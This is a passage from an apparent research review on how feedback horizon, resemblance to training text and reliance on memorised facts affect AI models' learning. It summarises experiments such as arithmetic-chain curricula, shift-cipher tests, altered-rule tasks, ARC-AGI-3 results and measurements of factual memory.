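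The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects, using data from the same scripts, so the data was probably not the problem. Park and colleagues blame the way many of these methods estimate how good a situation is. The model bases its estimate for one step on its own estimate for the next, so an error in a late estimate spreads to all the earlier ones. Next-token prediction doesn't have this problem because the text always contains the correct token.

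They tested this explanation on simulated combination locks with between 256 and 4,096 positions. At each position, one of two actions moves the model forward and the other sends it back to the start. One method updated each estimate from the next position, and another looked 64 positions ahead. On the longest lock, information about the goal has to pass through about 4,096 estimates with the one-step method but only 64 with the 64-step method. The one-step method got worse faster as the locks grew, although the correct values were equally complicated for both methods.

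Looking several steps ahead also helped substantially on the robot tasks. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, shortens the sequence of decisions as well as the sequence of estimates. It generally performed best, even with the original small network, and it kept improving with more data where the standard methods had stopped. A thousand times as much data did not enable the standard methods to overcome the difficulty of a long horizon, but a different algorithm overcame much of it.

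This barrier may not apply to language models. GRPO, a common method for training them, compares the final scores of several attempts at the same problem, so it does not build up a long chain of estimates. Credit assignment is still noisy, though, and rewards still become rare when a task has many steps.

### Chains of school arithmetic

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) studied rare rewards in Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They linked word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic questions, so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem.

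In one example, a babysitter earns $10. A wallet costs ten times that, and a girl who has half the price and receives $45 in gifts needs another $5. The 5 then becomes the number of pages in the letters a man writes to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The model gets a reward only if its final answer is 1,040.

Before this training, the model solved 82.79% of single problems. If its mistakes were independent, it should have solved 68.54% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.06%. The table compares the prediction with the model's accuracy before training, after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on single problems, and after a curriculum that went up to five problems.

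| Problems in the chain | Predicted if mistakes are independent | Before training | Trained on single problems | Curriculum up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.79% | 82.79% | 83.24% | 85.97% |
| 2 | 68.54% | 35.06% | 39.42% | 58.51% |
| 3 | 56.75% | 20.07% | 18.37% | 36.39% |
| 4 | 46.98% | 6.70% | 2.95% | 18.77% |
| 5 | 38.89% | 3.57% | 2.08% | 9.82% |

Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require skills that single problems don't, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Before training, the model's accuracy on two-problem chains was 51% of the accuracy predicted from its single-problem score. After the curriculum, it was 79% of the accuracy predicted from its improved single-problem score. Getting better at single problems therefore accounts for only a small part of the gain.

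Another possible explanation is that linking the problems makes each one harder. The substitution changes the numbers, so the second problem in a chain differs slightly from the one the model was given when it scored 82.79%. The new numbers may be more awkward, and the model may have seen the original problems in pretraining. The curriculum could then have helped partly by giving the model practice with unfamiliar numbers. Testing the altered problems one at a time would show whether they are harder.

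Some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of task, which is harder to explain by practice with numbers. Accuracy on propositional logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, whereas training on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%. But scores on geometry problems and the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, fell slightly.

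The curriculum had five stages of 200 training steps, each with longer chains than the last. Motwani and colleagues compared it with three other ways to spend the same amount of compute:

- Training only on five-problem chains gave 1.49% accuracy on those chains, which was worse than no training at all.
- Training on a random mixture of all five lengths gave 0%.
- Training only on single problems gave 3.87%, barely above the starting point of 3.57%.

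The curriculum's 9.82% is much better than any of these, though the model still got about nine out of ten chains wrong. Most of the improvement came before it trained on any five-problem chains, since it already solved 9.23% of them after the stage with four problems. It also solved 2.22% of eight-problem chains, up from zero. Motwani and colleagues think the model learned new skills, although researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning can add skills that the original model lacks.

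### From exponential to polynomial cost

Motwani and colleagues also explain mathematically why the order of training matters. When the reward comes only at the end, the quality of the training signal is proportional to the number of attempts times the chance of success. The chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially.

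A curriculum avoids this by training on one more step only when the model is reliable at the earlier ones. To succeed half the time on a task with H steps, the model needs an error rate of about 0.69/H per step. The number of attempts needed for a useful update grows only in proportion to H.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and an untrained model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If a curriculum has already taught it the first 19 steps, with a 3.5% error rate on each, it will reach the last step about half the time. It will get that step right half the time, so about one attempt in four will earn a reward.

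The total amount of training needed with a curriculum is polynomial, meaning it grows as a fixed power of the number of steps. This is far slower than exponential growth, but the total can still be large. In the same simplified model, rewarding every correct step gives a similar improvement.

The proof assumes that the model has separate parameters for the skill needed at each step and does not forget earlier steps while learning later ones. It also assumes that improving at a step does not become too hard as the model gets better at it. Real neural networks share parameters between skills and do forget, so the result explains why a curriculum can help but does not predict how much it will help.

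A curriculum also requires shorter versions of the task that someone can check. Arithmetic chains provide these automatically, because cutting a five-problem chain after the third problem leaves a three-problem chain. Running a company for a year has no obvious equivalent, because the first month's profits may be a poor guide to whether the company's decisions were good.

Where suitable short examples exist, they can partly replace long ones. In another experiment, Motwani and colleagues halved the number of four-problem chains and added single problems to keep the total the same. Accuracy on four-problem chains was 16.08%, compared with 16.62% when training used equal numbers of each length, but the mix with fewer long chains used about 24% more training tokens. The extra training is worthwhile if long examples are expensive to collect.

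### Agents that work for hours

The attempts in h1's training were at most 1,536 tokens long. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used much longer tasks, training a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce the results of machine learning papers by reading each paper, writing the code and running the experiments. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours and produces more text than the model can take in at once.

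Liu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate thousands of records of the work, which Claude 4.5 Sonnet had produced. They split each record into overlapping pieces and began every piece with the instructions and the paper, so the model could learn from a late part of the work without seeing everything in between. They then used reinforcement learning with a time limit of two hours, later raised to four and then six.

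| Stage of training | Score on PaperBench | Gain over the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before the split records | 38.63 | – |
| Imitation of split records | 55.92 | 17.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 | 1.37 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.65 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.59 | 3.94 |

On PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, nearly three-quarters of KLong's total gain came from imitation, before the model had learned anything from the results of its own attempts. This supports Cotra's point that recorded examples can stand in for quick feedback. KLong is also a poor test of the effect of horizon alone, because it had a great deal of demonstration data from a stronger model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 69.75 on PaperBench.

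The reinforcement learning results are promising but hard to interpret. Each longer limit came with extra training, and no model in the comparison started with a six-hour limit. Liu and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from lengthening the limit gradually and how much came from longer attempts or more practice. Performance on other tasks improved only slightly. The model fixed 314 of 500 software bugs on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 304 before reinforcement learning, and completed 8 of 48 hard tasks in a computer terminal, compared with 7 before.

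Incomplete reproductions could also earn partial credit during training. When time ran out, another AI model marked the code against a detailed checklist. The attempts all reached the time limit together and overloaded the marking model while other machines sat idle, so Liu and colleagues used those machines to start the next round of attempts. Such scheduling makes training on long tasks more efficient without any new theory of learning.

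Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, instead gave models more information during each attempt. They trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on simple science experiments in a text-based world and on tasks that use software tools. In the first half of training, the environment sometimes provided a suggested next step, such as entering the laboratory. In the second half, it sometimes provided extra information, such as how much of the task was complete. The researchers then tested the models without this help.

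Models trained with the extra feedback scored on average 2.82 percentage points higher than models trained without it. This gain is modest compared with that from ordinary reinforcement learning. With GRPO, the smaller model's score on the science tasks rose from 3.9% to 28.9% in the standard environment and to 34.4% in the enriched one. Yuan and colleagues tested the models at regular points in each run and reported the best score, which makes small differences less reliable.

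The extra feedback sometimes hurt performance. In one comparison, the score on requests with missing information fell from 41% to 34%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the hints made the model too quick to act when it should have asked a question. The science episodes were limited to 15 actions, so the results are weak evidence about tasks that last for hours.

### Whether small runs predict large ones

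All these experiments are much smaller than the training runs of leading AI systems, so it matters whether results from small runs carry over to large ones. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They fitted simple formulas to small training runs and used the formulas to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute.

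The predictions were fairly accurate. At 100 times the compute, the trained models performed somewhat below the forecast, with an error of about 11 percentage points in their expected win rate against other models. The large run also reached 54.0% on Craftax, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, though it used 135 billion frames of experience, compared with 4 billion for the earlier system.

Zheng and colleagues kept the discount rate at 0.999 throughout, equivalent to an h of 1,999 in the formula from the digit experiment, so they did not vary the horizon. Their results show that the amount of training reinforcement learning needs can be predictable within one game, but not how that amount would change if feedback took longer.

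Zheng and colleagues also found an irregularity in Craftax that a simple formula would miss. A larger model beat a smaller one at a low compute budget, lost to it at three times that budget, and won again at ten times. They think this happened because the models first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting when they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. Swapping one skill for another did not require a larger network, and the smaller model could practise more for the same compute. They doubt that a single scaling law holds for every environment, which is a problem for any forecast that uses a single horizon figure to represent the differences between tasks.

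### A barrier or a cost

Engineering seems able to reduce the difficulty of a long horizon when developers can divide the task into shorter pieces and check them, or reward partial progress. The h1 curriculum is the clearest evidence, because the order of training changed while the model, the source of the problems and the amount of compute stayed the same. KLong suggests that similar methods are practical for work lasting hours, although much of its gain came from demonstration data. Even the robot tasks became easier when Park and colleagues changed the algorithm.

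Tasks with no useful intermediate feedback give much less reason for optimism. It can take years to learn whether a contract holds up because the test is a future dispute, not because drafting takes many steps, and nobody can train a model on a shorter version of that dispute. An experienced lawyer could mark the draft immediately, but the model would then learn what the lawyer approves of, which may differ from what holds up in court.

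Hilton and colleagues spread credit over more steps, Park and colleagues and Motwani and colleagues used longer sequences of decisions, and Liu and colleagues allowed up to six hours of working time. None of these experiments tested how much harder a task becomes when the same short piece of work is scored a month later.

Researchers can use small models and toy chains to learn why training fails, but not to find the length at which a leading model would fail. The h1 model got one school problem in six wrong, so it stopped earning rewards once chains were more than a few steps long. A more reliable model would earn them on much longer chains. Real projects may be harder than arithmetic chains because part of the work is deciding what the steps should be. They may also be easier, because a programmer sees error messages along the way, while the h1 model was scored only on its final number.

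A better test would use a large model and a fixed set of software tasks, and vary only how often the model sees its test results during training. One version could show them after every edit, another after every ten edits, and another only at the end. Comparing the compute each version needs to reach the same success rate would measure the effect of less frequent feedback without changing the tasks, the demonstrations or the model's prior knowledge.

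## Experiments on how closely a task resembles the training text

Researchers have tested the second feature on Davidson's list, resemblance to pretraining, in controlled experiments. They give a model two tasks that need the same procedure, one common in the training text and one rare, and compare its accuracy on the two.

A task can resemble pretraining in three ways. It can have the same form, which is continuing a text. It can be common in the training text. Or its correct answer can be a likely piece of text, whatever the task is. Davidson's wording is closest to the first. Form distinguishes drafting a contract from folding laundry, but not one written task from another, because a language model does all written tasks by continuing text. The experiments therefore mostly test how common a task is and how likely its answer is.

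### Common and rare versions of one task

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Anyone who can undo a shift of 13 can undo a shift of 12 by the same method, but the shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online, because forums use it to hide spoilers.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode sentences in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They tested all 25 possible shifts on the same 100 news sentences, giving the models an example and telling them which shift to undo. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three and at least half with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with any other shift, including 2% with a shift of two. One, three and 13 are the three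 most common shifts in C4, a large collection of web text. A shift of two is hardly harder than a shift of three, so difficulty can't explain this pattern.

GPT-4 showed similar differences on other pairs of tasks:

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Put a sentence into Pig Latin, with the ending "-ay" | 39% | Use the ending "-uv" instead | 13% |
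| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% | Sort them in descending order | 80% |

The last row is a control. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 had trouble reversing the order only where the reversed version was rare, so reversal itself was probably not the problem.

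Counts from public web text are only a rough guide to what a model was trained on. A cipher shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text contained more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts than C4.

### Likely and unlikely answers

In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues kept the cipher fixed at a shift of 13 and changed the hidden sentence. They started with ordinary news sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones to get "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffled the words to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

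GPT-4 was also better at reversing a list of words when the answer was a likely sentence, succeeding 97% of the time compared with 53% when it was not. The likelihood of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 encoded text instead of decoding it, accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones.

Although a cipher has only one correct answer, the probability of that answer affects accuracy because the model has learned the cipher imperfectly and relies partly on which words are likely in English. Suppose that what it has learned about the cipher favours the correct word over a wrong one by ten to one. If both words suit the sentence equally well, the model outputs the correct one, but if the wrong word is 50 times as likely there, the combined odds are five to one in favour of the mistake. In one of the altered sentences, GPT-4 decoded "Copyright Users" as "Prophetic Users".

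People would probably also decode an ordinary sentence more easily than a jumbled one, because they can guess from context, so this weakness may not be unique to language models. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for a model than others, not that the model cannot do the harder ones. They chose tasks they expected GPT-4 to get wrong and mostly asked for the answer without any working.

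### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. They asked four models to add numbers in bases other than ten, to run Python code as if lists were numbered from one instead of zero, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. For example, 27 + 35 is 63 in base 9, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. A model that relies on remembered sums will give the base-10 answer, 62.

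A model could also fail because it had not understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues checked for this with much simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly but still did much worse on the altered tasks. Models generally scored above chance on the altered tasks, so some of what they had learned carried over, but in arithmetic the accuracy of some models fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

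The results for different bases suggest that familiarity matters more here than closeness to base 10. Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. Adding up to 16 worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap for GPT-4 but did not close it.

Wu and colleagues concede that the altered tasks may be inherently harder. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. They also think people could do the altered tasks given enough time, but they did not test this. A person would add more slowly in base 9 and would probably slip back into base 10 now and then.

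A third kind of evidence comes from comparing arithmetic on common and rare numbers. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied models whose training text is public, so they could count how often each number appeared. They gave GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, two worked examples and then asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. It was right 36% of the time overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth. It did far better at addition, where the gap was 17 points.

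Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times, so the model had plenty of exposure to them. But this is only a correlation, and common numbers are often easier to work with, as 10 and 20 are in multiplication. The cipher experiments are stronger evidence because they used the same sentences for every shift.

### What changed with reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early test of whether reinforcement learning removes these effects, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier experiments on a preview version of o1.

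With o1, the difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. The model joined first letters correctly 100% of the time and second letters 99.9% of the time. The difference returned on harder tasks. When every word to be sorted began with the letter "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It also used far more tokens to join second letters than first letters, although its accuracy was nearly the same, which suggests that a model like this may need more tokens for unfamiliar tasks but still do them.

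The probability of the answer still had a large effect on accuracy. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Working step by step helps a model follow the procedure, but each word of its working and its answer still depends partly on how likely that word is.

Later cipher experiments suggest that models do worse on rare versions of a cipher partly because they lack a reliable method. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate better instructions for a task. These instructions improved decoding most for the less common shifts, possibly because they explained how to handle shifts that run past the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models, including a low-effort version of o3-mini.

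The most thorough recent test uses chess. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave models 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players.
- Less familiar positions came from playing ten random moves for each side and did not appear in the database.
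- Unfamiliar positions had pieces placed at random on the board.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all played worse as positions became less familiar. With little or no reasoning, models played no better than chance on the random boards. They also made illegal moves much more often, although the rules are the same in every position. GPT-5 improved when it reasoned for longer, but each token of reasoning brought a smaller relative improvement on unfamiliar boards than on familiar ones.

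Random boards may be harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Several pieces may be under attack at once, so a careless move does more damage than in an opening. That would affect any player, and Pleiss and colleagues allowed for it partly by comparing the models with random play. The illegal moves are better evidence that unfamiliarity matters, since a player who knows the rules should not break them more often on a strange board. But the researchers ran Claude and Gemini at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results understate what those models can do.

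Programming tests are closer to real work, and the same problem can be set in a common language or a rare one. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) uses languages invented as jokes or puzzles. GPT-5.4, on its highest setting, solved at most 9 of 80 problems in Befunge-98 and 5 of 80 in Brainfuck, and none of the models solved any problem above the easiest level. These languages are rare because they are very hard to program in, so the low scores reflect both unfamiliarity and difficulty.

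*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) avoids most of this problem by using practical languages. Four models averaged 79% in Python and Java. They scored lower in less common languages such as Lua, Haskell and Julia, though in several cases the results were comparable, and even the open-source models usually solved more than half the problems. The models made a clearly different pattern of errors in Gleam and MoonBit, two new languages with almost no public code. A modest number of training examples may therefore be enough, and serious difficulty may begin only where there are hardly any.

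### When resemblance causes mistakes

A task can also resemble the training text too closely. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested trivial versions of famous puzzles. One such puzzle might ask how a farmer can get a fox, a goose and some grain across a river in a boat that holds everything at once. Every model did better when the researchers kept the logic of these easy puzzles but reworded them so that they no longer resembled the famous ones. Models trained to reason did better than the rest.

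Newer models show the same effect. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on plain questions phrased like riddles. All nine did worse on these than on genuine riddles because they looked for a clever answer when the obvious one was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drops, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest. The models may have done well on the genuine riddles partly because they remembered the answers.

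*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that 11 leading models rarely adjusted their reasoning when a small change to a known puzzle altered the problem. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which changed the rules of arithmetic, models often gave the answer that would have been right under the normal rules. The models in these two studies failed because they had practised a different version of the problem, whereas models fail on rare ciphers, such as a shift of 12, because they have had little practice with them.

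The distinction matters for automation because many jobs contain near copies of standard cases. For example, a contract may follow a common template except for one clause that reverses who pays for repairs. The resemblance helps the model draft most of the contract but also makes it more likely to get that clause wrong.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning can teach a model things that pretraining did not, a task's resemblance to the training text should matter less as companies do more reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics and programming. They concluded that current methods mostly do not teach models things that pretraining did not.

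The comparison depends on how many attempts each model gets. The pass@k measure counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems. With one attempt per problem it solves about ten, but with 128 attempts it will almost certainly solve all 100. Suppose reinforcement learning then produces a model that always solves 80 of the problems and never solves the other 20. It scores 80 with either one attempt or 128, so training has made it much more reliable but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

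Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. The trained models used lines of reasoning that the original model could already produce, and the range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training went on. Training a model on a stronger model's output did add new ways of reasoning, which is another advantage of demonstration data over trial and error.

For people who use a model for work, an increase in its success rate from 10% to 80% may matter more than whether the ability is new, because a user who can't check answers can't pick out the one good attempt in ten. If a program can check the answers, a company could get much of the same benefit by running the original model many times.

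Other researchers have found what look like new abilities, including Motwani and colleagues with the h1 curriculum. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, review several more. In one experiment, trained models could combine functions in ways that the original model could not. (Xiang Yue, a co-author of this paper, is not the Yang Yue who led the sceptical one.)

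Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why the results conflict. Outsiders don't know what text commercial models were pretrained on, so the researchers trained their own small models, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems that each needed two to ten operations. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on problems of various lengths, and counted an answer as right only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

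On problems of the lengths used in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the success rate for a single attempt but not for 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original model could solve only occasionally, raised the 128-attempt success rate on longer problems by as much as 42 percentage points. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations worked less well because successes were too rare, as they were when the h1 model trained only on five-problem chains.

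On this evidence, both sides are right, but about different tasks. Mathematics and programming were already common in pretraining, so reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable at them. It produced new abilities on tasks just beyond what the model could already do.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues directly varied how familiar models were with the setting of an arithmetic problem. The same arithmetic can be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained models on problems of every length in one setting, but on only the simplest, two-operation problems in the other, and varied the number of these. They then used both settings equally in reinforcement learning. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer what they knew to it. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve problems in that setting with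 as many as 20 operations.

The 1% figure will not apply directly to large models. One per cent of this pretraining data is 100 million tokens, and hardly any office task makes up 1% of the web. GPT-4 learned to undo a shift of 13 from what must have been a far smaller share. The threshold probably depends on the size of the model and the total number of examples. More generally, the model did not need to see the difficult version of a task in pretraining, as long as it had seen simple examples that covered the parts.

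Developers can also supply those parts themselves. Zhang and colleagues added a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which the model continues to predict text, but on material close to the tasks that come next. With the same total compute, this combination did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. A company that wants to automate an obscure kind of paperwork can therefore train the model on similar text first, if it can find or write enough examples. How closely a task resembles the training text thus depends partly on which tasks companies choose to work on.

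### Games that no model has seen

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to contain only unfamiliar tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the benchmarks' makers, describes the aim as puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". The first version, from 2019, consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% until 2024. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, uses small interactive games with no instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal.

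The score measures how efficiently a player learns. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the actions a player takes to complete each level, including those spent finding out how the game works, and compares the total with a human baseline. A player that finishes a level after many unnecessary actions gets little credit, so a low score can mean either that a model failed or that it took far more actions than the baseline.

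When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects every model to the games. The same model scored 99.9% with different software, which used OpenAI's features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long game. The 99.9% score is not comparable with the March result, but it suggests that much of the model's remaining difficulty was in keeping track of what it had learned.

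Unfamiliar rules are clearly not a permanent barrier. A rise this large in six months is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat patterns from their training text, because nobody had published solutions to the hidden games. It is much stronger evidence against that view than another high score in mathematics would be.

The rise is weaker evidence that familiarity no longer matters, because a preview of ARC-AGI-3 came out in July 2025 and developers had over a year to practise on similar games. A model can therefore have a lot of experience with games of that kind before it meets a new one. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra this way. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such practice would help even if every hidden game were new, because the model would already have some of the skills needed, such as testing what each action does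 and remembering the result.

The games also favour AI because they respond immediately to every action and require few facts to play. An unfamiliar task at work may have neither advantage.

ARC-AGI-3 has no familiar version of each game for comparison, so unlike the cipher and chess experiments, it cannot show how much unfamiliarity lowers a model's performance. However, those experiments tested older models. Claude Opus 4.6, which made more illegal moves on strange chess boards and was misled by false riddles, scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra may do much better on all three tests.

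## Experiments on tasks that reward memorised information

Davidson's fourth learning feature is that knowing many facts improves performance. AI should have an advantage on tasks with this feature because models are trained on far more text than a person could read. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 100,000 years to read without a break. A model doesn't necessarily retain everything it is trained on, and researchers have measured how much it does.

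### How much a model can store

A language model stores facts in the same parameters that it uses for grammar and reasoning. It learns that "Dante was born in" continues with "Florence" by predicting the next token, which is also how it learns grammar. Much of this storage seems to happen in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and work rather like a lookup table.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information small language models can memorise by training them on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, in *Physics of Language Models*. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender, all chosen at random so that a model could not guess them. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so one person's details amount to 47.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how many bits a model had stored from how well it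 predicted the names and details, ignoring the rest of each sentence.

Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their shape, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store the facts about roughly four million of these people. Models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. Removing the feed-forward layers did not change how much models stored after 1,000 exposures, so other parts of the network can store facts too.

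Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. They gave a model more and more strings until the amount it stored stopped rising. A model with a million parameters could hold about 5,000 strings.

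The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted every bit of a meaningless string, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their models probably also used some capacity to learn the sentences around them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.78 bits per parameter in models that memorised random labels, so no single number applies to all material and training methods.

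The table shows what these rates would mean for a small model and for one with 1.6 trillion parameters, about the size of the largest open models.

| Parameters | Facts seen 100 times (1 bit) | Facts seen 1,000 times (2 bits) | Random strings (3.6 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 7 billion bits (0.9 GB) | 14 billion bits (1.8 GB) | 25 billion bits (3.2 GB) |
| 1.6 trillion | 1.6 trillion bits (200 GB) | 3.2 trillion bits (400 GB) | 5.8 trillion bits (720 GB) |

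Allen-Zhu and Li believe that the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so even the small model could hold all of it. This is a rough guess, which implies less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word across about 20 billion words of text. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, storing the exact wording would take at least 60 billion bits, or four times the small model's capacity.

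Real models probably fall well short of these totals because most web text contains few useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for useful facts seen 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 for those seen 1,000 times. Putting a special marker, which could be a web address, in front of the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

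### Common facts and rare facts

Repetition matters in real training text as well. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and over 55% when 10,000 did.

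Kandpal and colleagues found that people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents in the first training run. This is good evidence that the documents caused the higher accuracy, although the document counts were imprecise. In a check of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

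Larger models recall more rare facts, but recall improves slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents, which is over 600,000 times the size of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. This extrapolation is too long to be a reliable forecast, but it suggests that size alone will not fix poor recall of rare facts.

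Better training methods may not help much either. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 increasingly obscure questions about facts such as the founding years of institutions and the specialisms of little-known computer scientists. Among 93 open models, size explained about 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size, although small models have caught up quickly with larger ones on reasoning tests. Li's explanation is that a model can learn a more compact method of reasoning, but it cannot work out the year a museum opened from anything else it knows.

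Li's method may exaggerate the link with model size. He discarded questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which favours questions that larger models do better on. This filter is less likely to explain the lack of improvement over time.

The largest models have memorised a great deal of information. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 obscure questions with more than one documented answer, without letting them look anything up. The three strongest models gave at least one correct answer to all but 2.19% to 2.65% of the questions. Models were much less likely to give all the documented answers. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so 5% of the time on average, and the best open model with over a trillion parameters did so 52% of the time.

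### Wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer or make something up. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of this with 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. One example, quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), is the question of what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". Leading models frequently give confident wrong answers when they should decline, even though the test's instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer.

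Penalising wrong answers can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another gets 50 right and 10 wrong and declines to answer the other 40. The first has higher accuracy across all 100 questions, but if a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, it scores 20 and the second scores 40. The second model may well be more useful to a lawyer who has to check every citation.

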